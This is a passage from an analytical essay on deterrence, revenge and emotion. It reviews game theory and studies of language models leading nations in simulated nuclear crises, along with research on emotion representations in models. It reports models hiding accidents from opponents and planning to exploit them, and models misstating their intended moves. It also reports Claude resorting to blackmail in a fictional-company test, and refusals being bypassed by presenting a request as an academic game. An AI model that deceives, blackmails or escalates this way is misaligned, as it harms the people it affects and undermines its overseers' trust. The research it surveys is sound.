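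The same approach could prevent a war over a rival's growth. In the example of the disputed territory, war was worth 150 to the declining state and 230 to the rising one, out of a total of 400. Both would have preferred to avoid war if the declining state received between 150 and 170 over the four years, but the rising state could not be trusted to keep paying. If the rising state's program guaranteed the payments and nobody could alter it, the two states would have no reason to fight.

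Readable programs could even help when one side has private information. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) adapts an example in which one country does not know whether the other's army is weak or strong. A strong country could avoid a war by admitting inspectors, but they would also discover a weak point in its defenses. Without an inspection, the first country would not attack the weak point, because it would have to guess between two places and would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. If inspectors found the weak point, the first country would attack it, so the strong country keeps them out and the two may go to war.

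DiGiovanni and Clifton propose programs that disclose information only to programs that will not misuse it. The strong country's program would read the other side's program, check that it accepts a fair settlement and leaves the weak point alone, and only then reveal the army's strength. They prove that such programs can reach any efficient outcome that leaves each side at least as well off as it would be if the others punished it. An emotionless agent with this ability would have fewer reasons for war than Fearon's rational states.

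### How readable programs fail

If one player adds a blank line to Tennenholtz's program, the two players' texts no longer match and both programs cheat. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call such equilibria "very brittle" and study programs that run each other instead of comparing texts. A simple one cooperates outright with a small probability, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its action. Without that chance of cooperating outright, two such programs would simulate each other forever. A program of this kind treats programs that behave alike the same way, even if their code differs.

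A more serious problem is that an attacker can commit itself too. In the deterrence game, if the defender's program always retaliates, the challenger's best reply is to stay away, and the defender gets 6. But if the challenger's program always attacks, the defender's best reply is to give in, and the challenger gets 8. Both pairs are program equilibria. If the defender submits the program that always retaliates and the challenger submits the one that always attacks, each hoping the other will yield, the challenger attacks, the defender retaliates, and both get 1.

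*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies failures of this kind. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates one remedy with Chicken, where two drivers race toward each other and each can keep going or swerve. Each may expect the other to swerve, so they cannot agree on a fair compromise. But they can agree to make every outcome at least as good for both as it would have been without the agreement.

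| Choices | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

The players first write down "dare" or "swerve", and the agreement then determines what they do. If both write "dare", a lottery makes them crash with probability 5/12 and swerve otherwise, which gives each an average payoff of −2. The other improvements come from side payments and from an extra move that would be foolish without them. Every payoff moves halfway toward 5, so neither player has more reason to dare than before. A player who dares while the other swerves still gets 5, but in every other case a player does better with the agreement than without it.

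Two governments could likewise agree that if their commitments clashed, a lottery or a limited loss would usually replace war. The agreement has to bind both sides, and each has to trust that the other would have made the same choice without it. A government would have reason to refuse if it thought its rival was now taking risks more often because war had become less likely.

All these schemes assume that each side can read the program the other will actually run. Tennenholtz's players use a shared computer, which guarantees this, but a government could give its rival one program and connect another to its missiles. Even a genuine copy may reveal little if the program is a large trained model whose behavior nobody can predict by reading it. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe the abilities in their model as "inaccessible to current systems" and present the model as an upper limit on what cooperation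 could achieve.

### Building a wish for revenge

An agent that can change its own goals could give itself the motive it lacks. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* that an artificial general intelligence (an AI system with broadly human abilities) might do this to make its threats and promises more credible. In the deterrence game, moderate hatred prevented attacks, while extreme hatred led the defender to attack a peaceful neighbor. People cannot choose how much they hate, but a designer could set *h*, the fraction of the challenger's payoff that the defender subtracts from its own, at 1/2, which is enough to deter an attack but too little to cause an unprovoked one.

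The change would deter other agents only if they saw at least part of it and believed that the agent could not reverse it after an attack. The agent might not want to reverse it, because by then it would prefer retaliation. But with that preference it would have a functional counterpart of hatred, so it would no longer be an agent without emotions in any sense that mattered to its enemies.

### The cost of a threat that nobody can cancel

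On September 26, 1983, a Soviet warning system reported an American nuclear attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly suspected an error and reported a malfunction. An automatic system that treated the warning as proof would have launched a counterattack. Horowitz points out that AI might not make such errors rarer, because there are hardly any real nuclear attacks to train a warning system on, so designers would have to use simulations. Officers who trust the system too much might also stop looking for mistakes. As with an angry government, even rare false alarms can do more harm than deterrence prevents if the resulting war is destructive enough.

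A machine that always retaliates cannot forgive a mistake. If two such machines face each other and one strikes by mistake, they will trade strikes until one side has nothing left to fire. If each machine instead answered a strike with probability ρ (rho), the average number of strikes, including the first, would be 1/(1 − ρ), which is 10 when ρ is 0.9 and 2.5 when ρ is 0.6.

In the deterrence game, a challenger stays away as long as the chance of retaliation, ρ, exceeds 4/7. A defender programmed with a ρ of 0.6 could therefore leave two in five attacks unanswered and still deter. Few angry people could retaliate that precisely. But an enemy who saw one attack go unanswered could not tell forgiveness from weakness without reading the program, and in a nuclear war even 2.5 strikes would be a catastrophe.

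An override would allow someone like Petrov to stop a mistaken launch. But an attacker could then hope that a calm official would also use it after a real attack, when retaliation would no longer save anyone. Perimeter avoided some of this difficulty by waiting for explosions on Soviet soil, which sensors can confirm more easily than a distant launch. But the sensors could not show who had caused an explosion. If a Soviet weapon had exploded by accident while the link to Moscow was down, the official in the bunker would have had to decide with little means of finding out whose weapon it was.

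## How language models behave in simulated crises

No government is known to have given an AI system control of nuclear weapons, but researchers have let language models lead fictional nuclear powers. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from enormous amounts of human writing. Many of the people who wrote that text were afraid, proud or angry, so the models may differ from the idealized agent without emotions.

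In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues put five models in charge of invented countries. All five escalated in some form, often unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Their stated reasons included deterrence and the advantage of striking first. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices changed with the scenario.

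### Payne's tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) studied much longer crises. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival superpowers in 21 games. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself. The crises included a test of an alliance, a race for minerals and a warning that the other side was about to launch its missiles.

On each turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention in public and chose an action in private, and the two did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from 30 actions, which ranged from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. A side won by gaining a large enough lead in territory, or by being ahead when time ran out.

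In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets. In 76 percent, at least one side threatened the other's cities. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because random accidents in the simulation made its moves more extreme than the ones it had chosen.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened cities | Reached all-out nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
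|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

The wins exclude games between two copies of the same model. The figures for tactical use may be slightly too high, because Payne counts every action from a limited nuclear strike upward, including two threats against cities that a side could make without having fired anything.

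Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of nuclear-level actions, a category whose lowest step is announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration. After tactical nuclear use, they de-escalated 18 percent of the time according to the main text, and 14 percent according to an appendix that counts only 28 cases. Payne concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred. To know whether the threats had any effect, we would also need to know how often opponents de-escalated after conventional moves. The figures also measure whether a side backed down in a crisis already under way, and getting an opponent to back down is harder than preventing an attack.

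Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture of restraint to surrender, and no model ever chose one. The mildest action the models chose was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up about 7 percent of choices.

### Honor in the models' reasoning

Many of the models' written explanations for their choices sound like those of a leader defending wounded honor, with references to credibility, decline and the danger of looking weak. But Payne had given each leader a biography and a personality, and had described what was at stake in each crisis. Some of the explanations closely follow these instructions.

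| What the model wrote | What the instructions contained |
|---|---|
| Claude, leading a declining power, could not "afford to appear weak" because this "would signal terminal decline" | Appearing weak would speed up the country's decline, and defeat "would signal terminal decline" |
| Gemini, as the leader called Premier Beta: "my reputation is built on challenging the established order" | Premier Beta had staked his reputation on challenging the international order |
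| Claude, in the same role, feared the end of "my personal legacy" | Premier Beta's main concerns were prestige, ideology and personal legacy |
| Gemini described its "intuitive with bravado" style as a deliberate tool | Premier Beta's decision style was "intuitive with bravado" |

The instructions could have produced all four statements. They could also have produced much of the talk about credibility, because the simulation required each model to judge its opponent's credibility every turn. In one game, Claude cited its instructions as the reason to act, writing that "the scenario explicitly states this opportunity may not come again."

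Payne replies that each model played both leaders and kept its own style in either role. This is good evidence that the instructions did not fully determine the models' behavior. Gemini described unpredictability as a strategy in 29 percent of its turns, as in Nixon's madman theory, and Claude did so in 14 percent. GPT-5.2 never did, although it also played Premier Beta. But switching roles could not remove the emphasis on reputation, because both leaders cared about it. The other leader, President Alpha, worried about looking weak and cared most about credibility.

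The models also gave mostly instrumental reasons for not yielding. They argued that it would encourage rivals or lose allies, and a leader with no sense of honor might argue the same. No scenario let a model yield in secret with no further challenge to come, so the scenarios could not show whether the models valued respect for its own sake.

Revenge hardly appears in the passages Payne quotes. In the closest example, Gemini threatened to destroy the enemy's population centers if the attacks did not stop, because "we either win together or perish together." It made this threat as a deadline approached, when it could still gain something if the opponent gave in.

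### Missing fear and other explanations

In a summary for general readers, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Payne writes that the models showed little horror at nuclear war, although he had reminded them how destructive it would be. They treated a tactical strike as one more step in the contest. In the paper, he suggests that they may lack the fear that helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962.

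He also suggests that the models may have learned from the books of Cold War strategists, who often wrote about tactical nuclear weapons as usable. Or, he suggests, the human taboo against using nuclear weapons may be weaker than it looks. No crisis between great powers has led to nuclear use in 80 years, but there have been few such crises, and leaders might break the taboo under enough pressure.

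A lack of fear may explain why Claude and Gemini used nuclear weapons so readily, but GPT-5.2 presumably lacks human fear too and often did not use them, so its restraint needs another explanation. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every game against the other models. When it played itself, neither side went beyond nuclear signaling in 40 turns. Payne suspects that this restraint comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage of training in which developers reward a model for answers that people prefer, but he cannot confirm this without access to OpenAI's training data. Claude also held back in one way, threatening the enemy's cities in most games but never attacking them.

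In the scenario about an imminent attack, the models' choices depended heavily on what they believed. Payne told both sides that whoever struck first would probably survive and that whoever hesitated faced annihilation. In one game, Gemini launched an all-out attack on the fourth turn, reasoning that its opponent's repeated warnings hid preparations for a strike. As in the button games, expecting an attack is enough to explain striking first. In another game, Claude opened by pulling its forces back, noting that the intelligence had significant gaps and that acting on it might start the war it was trying to avoid.

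### Rules that rewarded escalation

The rules gave the models a reason not to concede. On each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and it gained more when the gap between the two sides' actions was larger. A side that made a concession therefore lost territory unless its opponent conceded at least as much. The two sides also could not end the game by agreeing to a settlement.

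In the opening example, the losses from war left room for a peaceful split. In the tournament, fighting wore down both armies, but a player won by gaining enough territory, and one side's gain was the other's loss. Because the score didn't count military losses, the bargaining range shrinks to a single point. A player who cared only about winning would have had almost no reason to compromise, except the danger that both sides would launch an all-out attack at once.

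The models did not see the numbers attached to the actions, but they could follow the territorial score. In one game, Claude noted that it was close to total victory. The models' refusal to concede can therefore be explained without honor. No humans played for comparison, so we also do not know whether people would have played differently.

Accidents made the opponents look more hostile than they were. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, the simulation had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with a more extreme one. Only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was unintended. Accidents happened on 46 turns, and no model told its opponent about them, although Payne had prompted the models to consider doing so. Some planned to exploit the confusion.

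The opponents treated these accidents as deliberate. A person who believed a border shooting was deliberate might become angry and want revenge. But the models had good reason to assume intent, because deception was common. Claude went further than it had announced in 70 percent of its actions in the middle of the nuclear range. The simulation also kept major betrayals on record for longer than ordinary moves, which may explain any grudge a model seemed to hold.

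### What deadlines did to GPT-5.2

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in all of its games with a deadline, compared with 17 percent of its games without one. On the last turn of a contest for minerals, it wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat."

This looks like desperation, but it also follows from the rules, because a player who is behind can safely wait only if there will be another turn. Before one of the two accidents that took GPT-5.2 to all-out war, the model had ordered several tactical strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets." So it kept some of its restraint even under pressure.

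The deadlines also came with more alarming stories, so, as Payne acknowledges, we cannot tell how much of the change time pressure alone caused. In one scenario, he told the models that only decisive nuclear action would succeed. In another, he told them that defeat would destroy their political system and that "all options must be considered." The instructions for the mineral race did not mention nuclear weapons, but GPT-5.2 used them there too, stopping at tactical strikes. This suggests that a winner-take-all deadline was enough to make it use nuclear weapons, and that the more alarming stories may have pushed it further.

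### Credibility when models played themselves

When Claude played itself, the two copies found each other highly credible and reached nuclear-level actions on turn 4. The game ended in a knockout on turn 7. Payne calls this a "credibility trap", in which believing the other side's threats speeds up a conflict. According to the usual theory of deterrence, that belief should make both sides more careful.

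This was a single game, and GPT-5.2's game against itself went differently. Those two copies also found each other highly credible, but they stayed at a low level of escalation for 40 turns. The scenarios differed too, with Claude's copies playing a rising power and a declining one, and GPT-5.2's playing two sides in a dispute over an alliance. The two games show only that credibility does not guarantee restraint.

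In the deterrence game, a believable threat worked because the challenger did better by staying away. In the tournament, a side that held back in response to a threat usually lost territory, so even a fully believable threat could leave it with reason to escalate. The effect of credibility also depends on what behavior opponents expect. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 reliably held back, and the other models learned to predict this and took advantage of it.

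### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested a larger group of models with separate questions instead of a game. The eight models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and four Chinese models: DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, GLM-4.7 and Qwen3. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation in a crisis and the rest about arms control, acquiring nuclear weapons and stopping others from acquiring them. Each model answered each version of every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers in total.

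In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or a nuclear strike. The share of answers recommending either nuclear option ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, and almost all of these were threats. Claude never recommended a nuclear strike. Gemini recommended one most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers, but it also chose no escalation more often than any other model, at 58 percent.

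These results look much less alarming than the tournament's, where 95 percent of games included nuclear use. Repetition explains a large part of the difference, because each game offers many chances to strike. The average tournament game had about 16 turns, or roughly 31 choices between the two sides. If each choice had a 2 percent chance of being a nuclear strike, independently of the others, about 47 percent of games would include at least one. Reaching 95 percent would take a chance of about 9 percent per choice, so repetition doesn't explain the whole difference. The rest could come from the scoring, the scenarios, the different versions of Claude and Gemini, or the way conflict builds up between two players.

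GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. Jensen and colleagues added sentences to some scenarios saying that the country's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. With these sentences, GPT-5.2 chose nuclear options only 4.2 percentage points more often. Alarming wording alone is therefore unlikely to explain why its behavior changed so sharply in the tournament, where it was also losing and running out of time.

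The country a model was advising made a bigger difference. In otherwise identical scenarios, the models chose a nuclear option in an average of 31 percent of answers when they advised North Korea and about 10 percent when they advised the United States. Some of this may reflect the countries' real policies. In a sample that Jensen and colleagues read closely, a quarter of the answers written for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. If a country's name can change a model's answers this much, the detailed personalities in the tournament probably had a strong effect too.

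Models that showed restraint in a crisis did not always cooperate elsewhere. Claude was among the least forceful models in the escalation scenarios, but it rejected arms control agreements more often than five of the other seven. The list of answers may partly explain this. When Jensen and colleagues let the models reject the listed answers in a small sample of prompts, the models did so in 14 of 24 arms control cases, and each time proposed cooperating on certain conditions. The tournament did not offer conditional deals either, so the available options may account for some of the models' apparent stubbornness.

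The models were also inconsistent when asked the same question five times. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions, and on 24 percent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. A single game, like the one Claude played against itself, might therefore have gone differently if repeated.

### Learned from books or caused by the game?

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) attributes the escalation to the models' training data. Strategists have written a great deal about threats and resolve, but little about how to accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and they keep their doubts private. A model trained on such texts might learn to sound resolute without learning the reluctance that goes unstated. This could explain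 both the talk of weakness and the absence of horror. It doesn't explain why GPT-5.2 was more restrained, since it was probably trained on many of the same texts.

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) suspect that AI players escalate because of how the games are set up. They had AI players lead two nuclear powers with a long-standing border dispute, and let them set their own goals and describe their moves freely. The players found ways to avoid war, even after one side received new tactical weapons. When League and Dawson told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

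This suggests that an assigned goal can matter more than any general readiness to fight. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and did not name the models. They also acknowledge that their game differed from the tournament in two ways: it assigned no goals and it let players invent moves. They say they don't know which difference prevented escalation. Letting players invent moves also creates a problem, because someone has to decide what each move achieves. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, warns that if a language model makes those decisions, it can cause escalation that no player chose.

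### Tests of newer models

The behavior of newer models also depends partly on the attitude that their instructions suggest. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested a group of models that included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2 in a simulated dispute over Greenland. The models escalated in 10.7 percent of cases with neutral instructions and in 28.6 percent with instructions that emphasized coercion.

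The language a model reasons in can affect whether it recommends a nuclear strike. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models the last move in a contest between a country with nuclear weapons and one without. A strike would win at once, with no possibility of retaliation. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended it far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. Fear of retaliation cannot explain this difference. Perhaps writing in Japanese about nuclear weapons focuses more on the victims, and the models reproduce some of its horror.

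Touchent also found that several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when he asked them directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. They answered once he presented the decision as a move in an academic game. Models that answer in a simulation might therefore refuse a similar request that looked real.

In an informal test reported in *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) asked models whether to destroy a missile battery that was about to kill 1,000 of their own civilians, if the strike would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 never struck in 32 trials when the enemy civilians were American, but did so 27 times when they were Chinese and 27 times when they were Iranian. This apparent favoritism resembles one of Hirshleifer's affections more than anger. But the larger Claude Opus 5.5 did not show it, and the smaller Haiku 5.5 showed it less strongly,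 so it does not seem to be a general trait of these models.

League and Dawson propose running one model through the same scenario a few hundred times to find out what causes escalation. They would vary whether the model can make any move or must pick from a menu, and whether it chooses its own goals or the researchers assign them. Researchers could test for honor in the same way by removing every mention of reputation from the instructions, letting the leader concede in secret, and offering a settlement worth more than victory. If a model still refused to give way, its instructions and the scoring would no longer easily explain the refusal.

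## Whether training gives models working counterparts of emotion

If a model refused to back down when neither its instructions nor the scoring favored refusing, the most likely remaining cause would be its training. The model might then have a functional counterpart of an emotion, meaning an internal state or disposition that affects its behavior in some of the ways an emotion would, whether or not the model feels anything.

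Someone who says that a model has a counterpart of anger could be making any of three claims:

- **The model represents anger.** Its internal activity follows a recognizable pattern when it processes text about an angry person.
- **The representation changes its choices.** When the pattern is stronger, the model acts differently.
- **The change does the work that anger does in deterrence.** The model retaliates even when it loses by doing so, and opponents who know this leave it alone.

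Whether a model can recognize anger, whether it has a working counterpart of anger, and whether that counterpart would lead to violence are separate questions, and each needs its own evidence. A historian can recognize anger in a king's letters without getting angry, and someone who gets angry may only slam a door.

### How a model could acquire them

Human writing is one possible source of working counterparts of emotion in models. A language model learns by predicting the next word, and it predicts better if it can distinguish a frightened character, who may run, from an angry one, who may attack.

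Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, looked for such patterns in the base version of Google's Gemma 2 27B, which has learned from text but has not been trained as an assistant. Hollowell had Claude write 205,200 short stories about 171 emotions, fed them to Gemma and calculated how its average internal activity for each emotion differed from the overall average. This activity differed mainly between pleasant and unpleasant emotions, and that difference matched human ratings with a correlation of 0.72, where 1 would be a perfect match. So a model can represent emotions before anyone trains it as an assistant.

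Anger and fear are both unpleasant and intense, so the two main differences Hollowell examined, pleasantness and intensity, do not separate them. People rate them differently on dominance, the sense of being in control, which Hollowell did not test. Much of the pattern Hollowell found was also present in the model's fixed codes for single words, before it had processed any sentence. Part of the pattern may therefore be knowledge of which words have similar meanings.

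Later training can strengthen emotional behavior. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) compares base and assistant versions of three models by having them continue replies in which Gemma had become frustrated, for example over an impossible number puzzle. It finds that assistant training amplified distress in Gemma. According to Hollowell, the three base models showed similar tendencies.

A second possible source is reward. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and comes to repeat those that earn reward. It could learn to retaliate if retaliation made opponents behave better, but the benefit comes late and depends on the opponents learning too. In one test in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (2020), purely selfish agents never learned to reciprocate, but agents trained with varying and uncertain degrees of concern for each other's rewards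 did. Some of these agents also took into account how an opponent had treated others.

Designers can also build in the motive. In *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019) found that selfish agents became more cooperative when they learned alongside agents built to reciprocate. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024) describes agents that get an extra reward for returning help and harm. This reward is like the value *r* that B put on hurting A in the opening example, except that it depends on what the opponent has done. The agent retaliates to earn the reward, but the designers added the reward to teach opponents to cooperate. McDermott and her coauthors drew the same distinction between an avenger's satisfaction and the function of revenge.

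None of these agents was a language model. But developers also use rewards to train language models, and a model rewarded for winning negotiations might learn to stand firm and keep doing so when it no longer helps. The experiments make this plausible but do not show that it has happened.

### Steering small models toward emotions

Researchers can test whether a representation affects a model's choices by activation steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the model's internal activity and observing how its behavior changes. Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) did this with 23 small models in *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*. They used descriptions of events that had made people feel anger, fear, disgust, sadness, happiness or surprise. For each emotion, they measured how a model's activity on those descriptions differed from its activity on the rest,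 then added this difference to the middle third of the model's layers while it made decisions.

The decisions came from seven games, including the prisoner's dilemma and the ultimatum game. In the escalation game, every bidder pays but only the highest wins, so someone who has already bid a lot is tempted to keep bidding. Lin and her colleagues presented the games as situations from the board game Diplomacy, the computer game StarCraft II and various jobs.

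The researchers measured how far steering moved a model's choices, as a percentage of the possible range, and how much of that movement was in the direction that research on people predicts. For example, if a model normally bids 40 out of 100 but bids 60 when steered toward anger, the shift is 20 percent. It counts as plus 20 if anger makes people bid more and minus 20 if it makes them bid less.

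The table shows averages over all the games for five of the models, which reasoned step by step before choosing.

| Model | Shift under emotion steering | Shift under random steering | Emotion shift in the human direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 39.3% | 40.1% | 6.3% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 37.6% | 38.4% | 6.1% |
| InternVL3 1B | 32.2% | 32.8% | 7.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 24.6% | 25.2% | 0.0% |
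| Qwen3 4B | 23.9% | 24.5% | 1.4% |

The random steering column shows that in all 23 models, steering in a random direction with no emotional meaning moved choices slightly more than steering with the emotions did. Most of the shift therefore seems to come from disturbing a small model's internal activity in any way.

The shift in the human direction is better evidence that emotion has an effect, because random steering produced almost no such shift. But it was small, averaging between about −0.4 and 7.4 percent depending on the model and whether it reasoned first. These averages are somewhat too low, because Lin and colleagues expected no effect in 19 of the 42 combinations of game and emotion and counted those as zero. They still conclude that emotion is not a stable way to control a model's choices.

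The most human-like results came from players who had to accept or reject an offer in the ultimatum game, where the shift in the human direction reached 38 percent in one model. But anger, disgust, fear and sadness should all make people reject more offers, so a model that simply became more likely to reject offers would look human under all four. The escalation game is closer to an international crisis and separates anger from fear, because anger should make people persist and fear should make them quit. The shift in the human direction was only between −1.5 and 6.7 percent in that game.

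It is also unclear how well the steering produced the intended emotions. In a separate check on Qwen2.5 models, Lin and colleagues steered one layer at a time and asked the model to name its current emotion. Steering toward anger made "anger" the most likely answer in at most 29 of 88 layers, and steering toward fear made "fear" the most likely in at most 7. The main experiment steered many layers at once, so it may have worked better.

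An emotional push shifted 18 of the 23 models more when they reasoned step by step. Lin and her colleagues suggest that longer reasoning gives an early bias more chances to build up. Shifts under random steering also tended to grow with reasoning, so a bias does not have to be emotional to grow this way.

### The dispute over "functional emotions" in Claude

The evidence that emotional representations change choices is stronger for a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) discusses a study in which Anthropic researchers found internal representations of 171 emotion concepts and concluded that Claude has "functional emotions". In a test set in a fictional company, Claude used blackmail 22 percent of the time. When the researchers steered it toward desperation and away from calm, the rate rose to 72 percent. When they steered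 it the other way, the rate fell to zero.

The opposite effects suggest that the direction of the steering mattered, since a mere disturbance would be unlikely to produce them. Goldenberg and Gross accept that the representations influence what Claude does. They deny that this is enough to call them functional emotions, because in their view emotions have two functions:

- They interpret a situation in light of its context. The same event may frighten one person and excite another.
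- They reorganize how the mind works in response. Fear, for instance, narrows attention, speeds up decisions about threats and prepares a person to flee, and these changes last for a while and then fade.

Goldenberg and Gross find mixed evidence for the first function. Claude does respond to the emotional significance of a conversation. But the Anthropic study identified each emotion by a consistent internal pattern, whereas in human brains the same emotion produces different patterns in different people and situations. They therefore think the study may have found Claude's concept of fear, for example, rather than a state that functions as fear.

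On the second function, they argue that Claude's representations affect its output just as any other feature of the context would. The model calculates each word with the same fixed structure, and they see no narrowing of attention or lasting change in motivation. They would accept evidence of a sustained reorganization across several systems, without requiring a body or conscious feeling. They point for comparison to groups under threat, whose attention can narrow and whose decisions can speed up even though no single body contains the group's fear.

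The argument about fixed structure is weaker than it looks. A model writes one word at a time and uses what it has already written to produce each new word, so an angry sentence early in an answer could influence everything after it. To meet that argument's standard, researchers might test whether a betrayed model pays more attention to the betrayer's moves for several turns and then gradually returns to normal.

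Deterrence requires an attacker to know that the model will retaliate. A consistent pattern inside the model would make retaliation easier to predict than the variable patterns in human brains do. It would not matter whether we called the pattern an emotion or a concept, as long as an attack reliably activated it and it reliably led to retaliation. The blackmail result does not establish either link, because the researchers induced the desperation themselves, and a model that is more likely to make threats may not be more likely to carry them out.

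### Emotion that comes from the context

In ordinary use, nobody steers a model's internal activity, so any emotion has to come from what the model reads or writes. In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had models imagine and describe a scene that would make them angry, happy, sad or anxious, without naming the emotion. The models then played the Iowa Gambling Task, in which a player draws 100 times from four decks. Two decks pay $100 a draw but have penalties large enough that the player loses money in the long run. The other two pay $50 a draw and leave the player ahead.

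Induced emotion did not reliably make the models' choices better or worse, but anger affected how particular models played. After a poor first 20 draws, GPT-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, recovered less in the next 20 if it had been asked to imagine an infuriating scene. Ho and colleagues interpret this as a weaker response to penalties. Qwen2.5-7B settled on one deck about 11 draws earlier when anger was induced, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. But GPT-oss-20b settled later under the same conditions, so anger does not generally make models settle early.

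If a model in a crisis responded less to its own losses, it would resemble the enraged B, which ignored what it would lose in a war. But the gambling task does not test retaliation, because nobody wrongs the player. The anger also came from a scene unrelated to the task, and in Halevy's experiment, frightening memories that were similarly unrelated did not make people strike first.

A model can also respond to the emotions of the person it is advising. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026) tested six commercial models with users who were considering premature decisions. When the users expressed distress, the models' average endorsement score, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4.6, rose from 27.9 to 41.8, but Claude Opus showed no significant change. This suggests that an AI adviser with no anger of its own might still endorse an angry government's plan, though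 the study did not involve angry officials.

### Paying to punish unfairness

An agent that deters as an angry person does must be willing to retaliate even at a loss to itself. In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this with GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. One player divided 30 points with another, and an observer with 10 points of its own decided whether to punish the divider. Punishment took away all the divider's points and between 0 and 9 of the observer's. Each round involved new players, so the observer could not gain by changing how a player behaved later.

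All four models punished more often than the 1,017 people in the study. People punished more as the division became more unequal and less as punishment became more expensive, but the models were much less sensitive to both. They rarely punished an equal split, but punished a split of 16 to 14 almost as often as one of 20 to 10.

The models also reported how they felt, on scales from unpleasant to pleasant and from calm to aroused. In three of the four, reported unpleasant feelings predicted punishment more strongly than they did in people, and the same three reported feeling better after punishing. Both people and models punished less when they were not asked about their feelings. Liu and colleagues conclude that emotion-like states guide the models' decisions, and that the models did not just inherit the link between emotion and punishment from their training text.

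The experiment does not rule out that explanation. A model that has just written that it feels terrible about an unfair split may then punish because people in stories do. Each model also had instructions to play a particular participant, including that person's age, gender and sensitivity to injustice, so it may have been predicting how such a person would act. And the points were worth nothing to the models, whereas the human participants could exchange theirs for a little money.

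An opponent who wants to avoid punishment may not care whether a model is outraged or imitating outrage. If the model retaliates either way, the threat works. But a model that punishes a split of 16 to 14 as readily as a much more unequal one is dangerous to rely on for deterrence, because in a crisis it might start a war over a minor border violation.

### Retaliation and forgiveness in repeated games

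Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, studied retaliation in tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two players who cooperate earn 3 points each, and two who defect earn 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. After each round, the match had a fixed chance of ending, and the players knew what it was.

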